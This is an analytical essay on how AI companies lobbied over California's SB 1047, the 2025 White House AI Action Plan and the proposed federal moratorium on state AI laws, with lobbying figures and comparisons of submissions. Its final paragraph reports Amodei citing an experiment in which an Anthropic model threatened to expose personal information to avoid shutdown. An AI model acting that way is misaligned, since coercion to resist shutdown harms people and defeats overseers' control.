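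OpenAI announced its opposition in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, the same day that Amodei wrote to Newsom. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, supported the bill's focus on the safety of frontier models but argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate those models. His main reasons were that weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security, that the federal government employs most of the people who understand them, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow American companies in their competition with China (OpenAI, 2024).

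Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. This was nearly true, as Kwon objected to California's attorney general and the new board enforcing safety protocols, but not to requiring protocols, tests or audits. Wiener was also sceptical that the federal government would act. Amodei agreed that federal regulation might be best in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time, because he thought serious misuse could be possible within one to three years.

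The argument for federal regulation had some merit, because a state that hired its own weapons experts would compete with Washington for a small pool of people. SB 1047 partly addressed this by requiring developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. The bill also would not apply where federal law preempted it, so Congress could have replaced it at any time with the kind of federal rules that OpenAI said it wanted.

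OpenAI was not supporting any such rules at the time. Kwon mentioned three bills in Congress that the company had endorsed. One would have given congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, another would have widened researchers' access to computing power and data, and the third would have funded AI education. As he described them, none would have required OpenAI to do anything before releasing a model. He did not mention the licensing agency that Altman had proposed in May 2023.

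OpenAI had already preferred federal rules, but its objection to state rules was new, and SB 1047, which it opposed, resembled parts of its own plan. OpenAI did not yet ask Congress to preempt state law, and it accepted that states could regulate deepfakes and bias in hiring.

Kwon also repeated a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat on the House Science Committee, that companies might move elsewhere or withhold their models from Californians. Lofgren had written to Wiener two weeks earlier (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill. Wiener answered such predictions by recalling that tech companies had said everyone would leave the state over its 2018 privacy law, but had stayed.

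### Google, Meta and the supporters inside the industry

Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", LAist reports. Its position had changed less than OpenAI's, because Google had never asked for special rules for frontier models.

Meta's objections were more specific. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained in a June letter to Wiener of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He was right that there was no agreed way to test a model for catastrophic risks. The final bill let each developer choose its own tests, which reduced the problem but left companies unsure what a court would later consider reasonable.

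Sherman also argued that the bill would discourage open release. Wiener replied that it did not ban open-source models or cover startups. Both claims could be true. Someone who downloads a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards for far less than $10 million. Under the final text, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care against harm from copies altered this cheaply. A developer that kept its weights private could cut off a dangerous user, so the bill would have burdened Meta more than OpenAI or Anthropic. Whether this was a flaw depends on whether one thinks a company should release weights when it cannot prevent their misuse.

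Elon Musk, the head of xAI, supported the bill, in keeping with his call for a pause the year before. Some employees at Meta, OpenAI and Google disagreed with their companies and signed a letter in favour of the bill, as Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter* reports.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI earlier that year, also supported SB 1047. He told CalMatters that companies should not be trusted to follow their own procedures when "a lot of money and power and reputation is on the line". He cited a 2022 incident in which, by his account, Microsoft had offered an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the required approval. He believed the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. That is hard to know, especially because the bill's thresholds would have excluded most models of that period.

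### Newsom's veto

Newsom objected to the bill's design, but he did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act (Newsom, 2024). He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

Newsom first argued that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Microsoft and Anthropic had raised this problem in 2023. The bill let a state agency update the computing threshold, but the agency could not have extended the law to a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train. This was a real gap, but closing it would have meant regulating smaller developers, which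 startup founders and investors feared. A law that covers only the largest models is still useful if those models are the most likely to develop new dangerous abilities first.

Newsom also objected that the bill did not take into account how people would use a model. It would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", he wrote, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. IBM and Google had favoured regulation by use in 2023. That approach makes sense for problems such as biased lending, but it works less well for the harms in SB 1047, because someone seeking help with a biological weapon could use an ordinary chatbot that nobody would have classified as high-risk. The bill's tests concerned critical harms, so a company would not have needed a separate safety case for each routine function.

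Finally, he argued that regulation should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. Anthropic and Meta had both pointed out that there was little agreement on good safety practice. But SB 1047 would have produced some of the missing evidence by requiring companies to record their tests, report incidents and submit to audits. The lack of evidence was a better argument against detailed technical standards, which the final bill mostly avoided, than against disclosure.

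TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's complaint that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. The companies' letters cannot fully explain the veto, since Newsom rejected the argument for leaving the matter to the federal government. But he opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he had publicly warned legislators against overregulation.

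He then asked Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, and other experts to develop an alternative. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes this group in its analysis of SB 53, Wiener's next bill on frontier models.

### Microsoft's new ally and the growth of federal lobbying

In November 2024 Microsoft issued a joint statement on AI policy with Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI startups. Microsoft had called for a licensing agency in May 2023, but Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had argued in an August 2024 letter to Wiener that even SB 1047, which required no licence, would hinder investment, weaken America's lead and put arbitrary obstacles in the industry's way.

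The developers were also increasing their federal lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic had no federal lobbyists in 2022, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic spent $280,000 and then $720,000, according to PowerMap (2026), a website that compiles lobbying disclosures. In 2025 each company spent about eleven times as much as in 2023.

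The older companies already had large lobbying operations. Raw Story reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, spent 12% more in 2025 than in 2024, while Microsoft spent 2% less, which implies 2024 totals of about $14.8 million for Alphabet and $10.3 million for Microsoft. The 2025 totals for Meta and OpenAI below come from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, and Anthropic's comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives figures for the first half of 2026 for every company except Meta. Meta's quarterly figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

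| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Federal lobbying in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | $2.22 million, January to June |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.53 million, January to June |
| Meta | $26.29 million | $7.1 million, January to March; $5.9 million, July to September |
| Google | $16.62 million for all of Alphabet | About $6.5 million, January to June |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | About $5 million, January to June |

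In the first quarter of 2026, Google spent $2.9 million on lobbying, while Fortune (2026) gives $4.13 million for Alphabet as a whole. The two figures are not directly comparable because Alphabet also reports lobbying by other subsidiaries.

These sums cover everything a company raises with the federal government. Meta lobbies on many issues besides AI. OpenAI has sought support for its data centres, and Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls and cybersecurity as well as safety standards. The filings also leave out lobbying in state capitals, so they don't show what the companies spent fighting SB 1047. More lobbying doesn't necessarily mean more opposition to regulation, either. Anthropic, which had judged SB 1047 probably worth having, was outspending OpenAI by 2026.

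The disclosures show that many more people now work to influence federal AI policy. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 168% more than three years earlier. Clients paid lobbyists almost $130 million for AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

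## What developers told the White House in early 2025

When Donald Trump returned to office, the developers had to make their case to a government that distrusted Biden's approach to AI. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI order and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", as Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* recalls. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for an AI Action Plan to achieve this.

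Also on 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. R1 was nearly as good at reasoning as the best American models, and anyone could download its weights. In Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, called this a "Sputnik moment". He argued that the United States could not respond if companies had to follow different laws in different states.

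That interview appeared on 6 February, the day the government published the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action* (2025). Officials asked for comments on how to strengthen America's position in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding companies back, a framing that invited complaints about regulation.

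On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit of governments in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He also warned that when large, established companies ask for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would serve the public or the companies. Any developer that repeated its 2023 request for licensing would have invited the suspicion that it was serving itself. The developers' comments to the White House therefore show what they thought would persuade this administration, which may not be everything they wanted.

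The comment period closed on 15 March. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, lists 10,068 responses on its page of comments received.

### OpenAI's offer

On 13 March, OpenAI submitted five groups of proposals signed by its vice president of global affairs (Lehane, 2025). The first was headed "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate". It proposed that companies cooperate with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and that the government protect them from certain state laws in return.

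Under OpenAI's proposal, a company would deal with a single office under the Commerce Department, perhaps a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Officials could test models at secure federal sites, learn about their risks and abilities, and examine foreign models for hidden back doors. They would also coordinate technical standards for protecting frontier models against national security risks. The company would receive classified information about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection for any information it shared. It would also get "liability protections", including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". OpenAI gave California's SB 1047 as an example of such a rule.

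To show why companies needed this relief, OpenAI counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. The number is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* points out that not all the bills had requirements for the private sector, and only a minority of the laws that states enacted that year did. If preemption covered only rules on frontier model security, as OpenAI's detailed proposal suggests, nearly all the other bills would have been unaffected. The one measure that OpenAI named, SB 1047, was not law because Newsom had vetoed it the previous September, so OpenAI was asking for protection from laws that states might pass later.

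OpenAI proposed giving the protection to "participating companies". Preemption normally removes a state law for everyone, but OpenAI seems to have had in mind something closer to a safe harbour, which a company earns by taking part. This could have given officials some power over developers, such as the ability to withdraw protection from a company that refused a test. But OpenAI did not say what a company would have to do to keep its protection, or whether failing a test would have any consequences.

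A footnote acknowledged that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so OpenAI needed Congress to pass a law restraining the states. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, wrote that OpenAI did not want federal legislation, but that is true only of legislation that would bind the company.

OpenAI asked for protection from the state rules without offering a binding federal standard to replace them. In 2023 it had proposed a licensing agency, and in its letter against SB 1047 it had argued that regulating frontier models should be left to the federal government. The new proposal resembled a moratorium, except that it had no end date and covered a narrower set of laws. Elsewhere in the submission, OpenAI wrote that developers should follow "common-sense technical standards" and be "held accountable when they don't", but its preemption proposal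 included no way to hold them accountable.

The government would also have gained little it did not already have. As Meyer notes, most of the leading companies had already volunteered under Biden to let officials test their models. But the new administration had begun dismissing staff at the institute that ran those tests, and a formal agreement might have kept the testing going.

### The argument from competition with China

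OpenAI's case for preemption rested mainly on competition with China. The company argued that China's Communist Party was determined to lead the world in AI by 2030 and that its systems would spread authoritarian control. The administration already agreed that America had to win, so the dispute was about whether state laws made that harder.

OpenAI then argued that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It cited DeepSeek's R1 as evidence, though it considered the model "at best on par with several US models". R1 showed that a Chinese company could come close to the frontier, but state safety laws cannot explain how it did so, because no state had yet enacted one for frontier models.

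The next claim was that state laws slow American developers down by making compliance expensive and reducing the quality of training data. OpenAI did not estimate the cost or delay of any particular law. Andreessen Horowitz's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* argues that developers could spend their resources dealing with a patchwork of state rules, which would make their products worse and lead users to turn to foreign ones. This danger is more serious for a startup without a lawyer than for OpenAI, although SB 1047 would have spared nearly all startups.

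OpenAI added that the burden is uneven because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is probably true of a developer that has no American offices and only posts its weights online. California could more easily enforce its laws against a Chinese company with paying customers in the state. Federal officials would also struggle to inspect a laboratory in China. If uneven enforcement is a good reason to reject state safety rules, it is also a reason to reject federal ones, including the licence OpenAI once proposed.

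OpenAI concluded from all this that the federal government should shield American companies from state rules on frontier models. That follows only if the delay those rules cause harms national security more than the rules help it, which OpenAI did not try to show. Anthropic (2025) gave the White House a reason to doubt it. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to keep China from training the most powerful models, but a thief who stole one such model would get the benefit of those chips anyway. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models from theft. Such a rule could help preserve America's lead, and a single federal version might well work better than several state ones. The China argument is therefore more convincing as a case for replacing state rules with a federal one than for simply removing them.

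Companies drew different lessons from R1. OpenAI also cited Chinese competition to argue that American developers must remain free to train on copyrighted material. Meta warned that export controls on open models would leave open models to companies like DeepSeek. Anthropic had found that R1 would answer most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user's malicious intent was obvious, and it wanted the government to be able to test such models quickly. Platformer, whose author disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, observed that OpenAI and Meta had lobbied for many of these policies before DeepSeek was well known. OpenAI had cited competition with China in opposing SB 1047 in August 2024, five months before R1 came out, so R1 did not lead it to the argument, though the argument may still be sound.

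The companies also disagreed about which chip export rules would help the United States compete with China. Just before leaving office, the Biden administration had issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers and capped most countries' imports of advanced American chips. Microsoft and OpenAI wanted more countries in the top tier, which had no caps. Google, itself a cloud provider, complained that the rule placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. But Anthropic wanted to close gaps in the controls. Countries in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review, and Anthropic asked the government to lower that number. It also wanted to stop sales to China of the H20, a chip less powerful than the H100 for training but very good at running models.

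### Google and Andreessen Horowitz on who should regulate

Google's request for preemption was shorter than OpenAI's but potentially broader. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked the administration to support preemption of state laws that "affect frontier AI models", while OpenAI had limited its request to rules that focus on the security of such models. A state law on chatbots for children, for instance, affects a frontier model that runs a chatbot, even though the law has nothing to do with weapons or stolen weights. Google also wanted a national approach to privacy, arguing that differing state privacy laws slow AI down too.

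Google's position on federal regulation had changed little since 2023. It wanted government to regulate particular uses of AI through each industry's existing rules, and to step in directly "only where demonstrably necessary". For the most capable models, it wanted the Commerce Department and NIST, the federal standards agency, to develop voluntary tests for major risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other countries would then accept the results of tests by a company's home government, an arrangement Google called "test once, run everywhere". An optional American test could therefore have exempted a model from government tests abroad.

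Google also asked that developers not be held responsible when customers or users misuse their models. It argued that whoever controls a stage of the process should be liable for it. The argument makes sense when a hospital adapts a model for its own patients and the developer cannot see how the hospital uses it. It is less persuasive when someone asks Google's own Gemini app for help with a weapon, because Google designs that app's safeguards. Anthropic had made the same point during the debate over SB 1047.

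Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047 but still wanted states to have a role in regulating AI. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) argued that the federal government should take the lead on AI models because the market for them is national, while states should police harmful conduct within their borders. Prosecutors and regulators would enforce existing laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection against people who misuse AI, and legislators would fill any gaps. Developers would not have to meet "onerous regulatory requirements based on speculative fear".

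The firm compared AI with computers because the law forbids people to use a computer to hurt others but does not dictate how to build one. Federal rules do dictate much of how companies build cars and aircraft, however, because punishing someone after a crash cannot undo the deaths. The comparison works well for a fraudster who uses a chatbot, but it does little to answer those who worry that a model could help someone cause mass casualties.

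### Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, Georgetown University student Dinesh compared the companies' submissions. Amazon explicitly asked for preemption of what it called a patchwork of state laws and described diverging standards as a "substantial risk". Microsoft complained that fragmented regulation diverts resources from innovation to compliance, and favoured voluntary, industry-led standards. In 2023, it had offered to help the government write and enforce a licensing system.

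Meta devoted most of its submission to defending open models. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that Meta also warned that differing state rules would raise costs and stifle innovation. Microsoft and Meta were both unhappy with state regulation, but a company could make the same complaint about fragmentation in support of strict federal rules.

PYMNTS reports that two companies that use AI in their businesses, Uber and JPMorgan Chase, also asked for preemption. Both thought that existing rules already covered much of what they did.

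### National security in place of safety

Platformer reported that the companies rarely used the word "safety", which it found once in OpenAI's submission and not at all in Meta's. The count for OpenAI is slightly too low, but the companies' language had changed, and they now discussed the gravest dangers as matters of national security. OpenAI and Google both mentioned the risk that frontier models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

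The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) was the most direct about these risks. The forum, an industry-funded nonprofit whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, told the White House that society must manage AI's risks to enjoy its benefits, and that the science of testing models was still at an early stage. It wanted government experts, who know things about weapons that companies do not, to evaluate models before and after release, with the companies' consent. It also urged cooperation with foreign testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

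The forum did not mention state laws, perhaps because its role was technical, though its members would also have found it hard to agree on a position. The companies still acknowledged catastrophic risk, even as some of them asked for relief from the state laws that might address it. They still wanted the government to help find dangers, as long as participation remained voluntary.

### Anthropic's submission

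Anthropic did not ask for preemption. Its submission of 6 March does not discuss state AI laws, and mentions state governments only in connection with permits for power supplies and data centres. Anthropic did not defend state AI laws to the White House either, although it had judged the previous August that SB 1047 was probably worth having.

The company expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as early as late 2026 or 2027, and it wanted the government to prepare. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, have NIST develop national security tests with the developers, and give officials the classified computing facilities needed to run them. To make American laboratories much harder to steal from, it proposed that the government share intelligence about threats with them, speed up security clearances, and write new security standards for the computers that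 train and run models. It also wanted the government to give companies that hoped to sell it AI an incentive to meet stricter security requirements.

Anthropic came closest to asking for a binding duty on developers. It wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks", but that the government first needed to be able to gather and weigh the evidence. This was weaker than its 2023 request that the government make outside testing a condition of release. It was also somewhat awkward, because Anthropic reported in the same submission that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was worryingly better than earlier ones at helping with parts of biological weapons development, which some readers would have considered enough evidence to require testing.

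Anthropic was even gentler on disclosure. It thought the administration should "encourage" companies to share more about how they test and protect their models, and to move towards a common standard. Platformer compared this approach to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter, because Anthropic had presented its concerns about AI risk in the language of national security. The comparison fits the tone, but Anthropic had made much the same requests of Biden's officials, and biological weapons and stolen models are national security concerns in any case.

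| Respondent | Preemption of state law | Mandatory duties for developers | Government testing | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, of rules on frontier model security | None proposed | Voluntary, in return for legal protection | Mentioned, including weapons and cyberattacks |
| Google | Yes, of laws affecting frontier models; a national approach to privacy | None specific to frontier models | Voluntary | Mentioned, including weapons and cyberattacks |
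| Microsoft | Complained of fragmented regulation | Preferred voluntary standards (Dinesh) | Not reported by Dinesh or PYMNTS | Not reported by Dinesh or PYMNTS |
| Meta | Complained of differing state rules | Opposed restrictions on open models (PYMNTS) | Not reported by Dinesh or PYMNTS | Not reported by Dinesh or PYMNTS |
| Amazon | Yes | Not reported by Dinesh or PYMNTS | Federal support for the science of testing | National security risks (Dinesh) |
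| Andreessen Horowitz | Federal lead on models; states police harmful conduct | Opposed for model development | Not proposed in its published summary | Dismissed "speculative fear" |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not mentioned | None proposed | Voluntary, before and after release | Central to the submission |
| Anthropic | Not mentioned | Testing, if evidence shows critical risks | Much larger federal capacity | Central to the submission |

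### What the Action Plan adopted

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Dinesh counted 30 policy goals in it, many of which matched requests from the companies. The administration promised faster permits for data centres, support for open models and more federal work on testing AI, including evaluations of Chinese models. The AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission, though it still considered strict export controls and transparency standards "crucial next steps".

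Dinesh concludes that the companies shaped the plan, and argues that the similarities cannot be a coincidence because federal law requires agencies to consider the comments they receive. That duty applies when agencies make regulations, and the plan was not a regulation. Trump had also promised deregulation before any company commented, so a shared dislike of regulation is weak evidence that the companies influenced the plan. Similarities between specific proposals are better evidence. Meta had asked for a nationwide data centre permit under the Clean Water Act, and the administration promised to explore one. OpenAI had asked for exemptions from environmental review for AI infrastructure, and the plan contained some for data centres.

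Dinesh is less convincing when he credits Meta with the plan's support for open models on the grounds that no other leading AI company discussed them. OpenAI had told the White House that America needed both open and closed models, and Andreessen Horowitz had also asked for support for open ones. On export controls, Google, OpenAI and Meta had all sought some loosening, but the administration chose to strengthen enforcement. That suited Anthropic, which had asked for more enforcement funding.

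The administration asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, to review investigations begun under Biden and to consider changing past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". Companies also stood to gain from this request, and Insurance Journal's *Trump’s AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025) identified Microsoft as a likely beneficiary.

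The developers got much less than preemption of state laws. The Senate had struck the moratorium three weeks earlier, and the plan relied on federal funding instead. Agencies with discretionary funding for AI would consider a state's AI rules when awarding it, and could give less to states whose rules might make the funding less effective. The administration said it would not interfere with prudent state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation. It did not define "prudent" or "burdensome", so a legislator drafting a safety bill would have had to guess whether it put a grant at risk.

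Dinesh describes this as "functionally enacting federal preemption". That overstates the effect, because companies would still have to obey the state's law. OpenAI had asked for legal protection, and cutting a state's grant would not have given it a defence in court.

The administration also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to evaluate whether state AI laws interfered with its work. TechFreedom, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, objected in *On AI Regulation, FCC, FTC Must Stay Within Statutory Authority* that the FCC has no power to preempt such laws. The American Action Forum warned in *The AI Action Plan* that the plan's main steps to protect innovation would be unenforceable unless Congress acted. Amazon, which had asked for preemption in March, praised the plan in July and said it would keep working "at the state and federal level" for consistent standards,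 according to the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

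## The attempts to block state AI laws, May to December 2025

By the time the AI Action Plan appeared in July 2025, Congress had spent two months on a proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. The proposal went further than most of the companies' March requests.

The idea of a moratorium was about a year old. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon, had proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. That December, a bipartisan House task force suggested combining preemption with a strong federal standard. Its co-chair, Jay Obernolte, told a conference in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing". A few months later, he was one of the main House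 supporters of a provision that would preempt state laws without setting a federal standard.

### Altman's testimony of 8 May 2025

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, put the idea to industry leaders at a hearing on 8 May, six days before a House committee approved the moratorium. Altman testified alongside Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the heads of the chip designer AMD and the data centre company CoreWeave. Lima-Strong (2025) published a transcript.

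Cruz described SB 1047 as a "California DMV for AI model registration" that had been overwhelmingly defeated. The legislature had in fact passed the bill by wide margins before Newsom vetoed it, and the bill did not create a register or require a licence. Cruz then asked how much harm a European-style "heavy-handed prior approval" process would do. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

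Two years earlier he had asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful models, which is a form of prior approval. This time he did not distinguish between light and heavy licensing. He warned of limits on training data, obstacles to building data centres and chips, restrictions on products, and standards set too early. He did not return to the tests for dangerous abilities that were central to his 2023 plan.

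Smith agreed with Altman and warned against pre-approval requirements "including at state levels", although Microsoft had also wanted licences in 2023. By the end of the hearing, however, he was saying that the federal government should be able to lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews".

Altman still accepted some regulation. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked him whether self-regulation was sufficient, he said no. He said some policy was good, but he had become more afraid of it going too far. When Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether NIST needed to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman said "I don't think we need it", but added that it could be helpful.

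Altman told Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, that a patchwork of state laws would be "quite bad" and that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". He wanted a single, light-touch federal framework. (Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, report that he said this to Cruz.) Finally, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" for the states, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me".

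He had therefore endorsed replacing state rules with federal ones, which differs from a moratorium that puts nothing in their place. But he did not publicly draw that distinction after the House passed such a moratorium. Obsolete reports that in June he again said, on the podcast *Hard Fork*, that a state patchwork would be "a real mess". He still wanted some regulation, preferably adaptable and aimed at risky capabilities, and doubted that a rulemaking process lasting years could keep up with the technology.

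### The House text

The House passed the moratorium on 22 May, 215 to 214, as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The text appears in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025).

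The last of these terms, "automated decision system", was very broad. It covered any process derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics that issued a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. That would include software that ranks job applicants or recommends rents to landlords. In March, OpenAI had asked for relief from state rules on the security of frontier models, but the House proposal offered relief from almost all state rules on AI.

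The bill would have let states keep laws whose main purpose and effect was to help AI spread, for instance by speeding up permits. The drafters apparently also meant to spare general laws that treat AI like any other technology, and Frazier and Thierer (2025) read the text that way in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. But the bill joined these conditions with "and". Taken literally, this meant a state law had to satisfy all of them, so a neutral law on fraud would have qualified only if its main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy. Companies would probably have tested the point in court, where a judge might have avoided that odd result by holding that a fraud law does not regulate AI.

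Shortly before the vote, House Republicans exempted laws that carry criminal penalties, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports. States could then have prosecuted someone for making a sexual deepfake, but they could not have enforced a law like SB 1047, which relied on civil penalties, until 2035.

The moratorium threatened 20 existing laws and 30 bills in California alone, according to The Markup. Public Citizen counted more than 200 laws at risk across the country.

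### The case for a moratorium

Thierer and Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, made the argument at length while the bill was in the Senate. They wrote that people in every state use the same AI services, and that the Constitution gives Congress the job of keeping interstate commerce free of obstruction. Each new state law, they argued, brings its own definitions, reports and audits. They cited two pending bills, New York's RAISE Act and a similar one in Illinois. Either might be tolerable alone, they wrote, but the costs add up and fall hardest on small laboratories and startups.

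This argument has some merit, especially for rules about how companies build models. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, and companies usually follow the strictest rules that apply to them. Legislators in Sacramento can therefore decide how a model works for users in Texas, who never voted for them. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told the Associated Press that "AI doesn't understand state borders" (Fortune, 2025).

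The argument is weaker for rules about how people use AI. A ban on deepfakes in a state's elections, for example, has little effect on people elsewhere. The House text covered both kinds of rules. The RAISE Act was also a poor example, because it was aimed at developers of powerful models and would have affected few startups. Small firms had more reason to worry about laws like Colorado's, which also applied to businesses that use AI in hiring. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported a moratorium even though he had signed that law.

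Supporters of the moratorium often said that state laws conflicted. Obsolete asked them for a case in which one state required what another forbade. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI, but he offered no pair of laws that a company could not obey at once. Colorado required companies to keep hiring data as proof that they had not discriminated, and California let people have their data deleted, but California's law made an exception for data that another law required a company to keep. The patchwork therefore did burden companies, but mostly because they had to keep track of the differences between state laws.

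Frazier and Thierer also answered the complaint that Congress was removing state rules without writing its own, noting that it had done so before. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred certain state taxes on internet access and online commerce without creating a federal tax, and in 1978 Congress stopped states from regulating airlines' fares and routes. They argued that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still protect the public from AI.

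These precedents only partly fit the moratorium. When Congress deregulated airline fares, the Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate airline safety, but no federal agency had comparable authority over frontier models. Cruz told his hearing that the internet tax moratorium lasted ten years, but Congress first set it at three, then renewed it several times before making it permanent in 2016. Legislators could therefore see how it was working before extending it. The House proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the start, even though AI was changing much faster.

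### Governors, prosecutors and parents

Members of both parties opposed the moratorium. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) describes a letter against it that 260 Republican state legislators, 259 Democrats and one independent signed on 3 June. Forty state attorneys general warned that the moratorium would nullify protections against AI-generated sexual images, deceptive deepfakes, automated phone scams and rent-setting algorithms. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to congressional leaders to defend their states' right to pass such laws.

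Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected that the moratorium would take away states' power to protect their residents while "offering nothing in return at the federal level". Both quotations are in Brown and O'Brien.

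Frazier and Thierer would reply that Garcia could still sue under ordinary liability law. That may be true, but a lawsuit comes after the injury. A state that wanted to require chatbot safeguards for children before any injury would have needed a law about chatbots, which the House text would have barred it from enforcing.

Catastrophic risk, the subject of the 2023 turn, played a fairly small part in these objections. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, lobbied against the moratorium, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she would not vote for "the development of skynet". But governors and attorneys general mostly talked about children, scams and the powers of states. People worried about frontier models gained many allies because the moratorium targeted every kind of state AI law at once.

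### Amodei's article in the New York Times

Anthropic publicly opposed the moratorium. In the New York Times on 5 June, its CEO, Dario Amodei, called the motives behind it understandable, since inconsistent state laws could be burdensome and might weaken America against China. But he considered ten years "far too blunt an instrument", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that in ten "all bets are off". He mentioned an experiment in which Anthropic's newest model had threatened to expose personal information to avoid being shut down.

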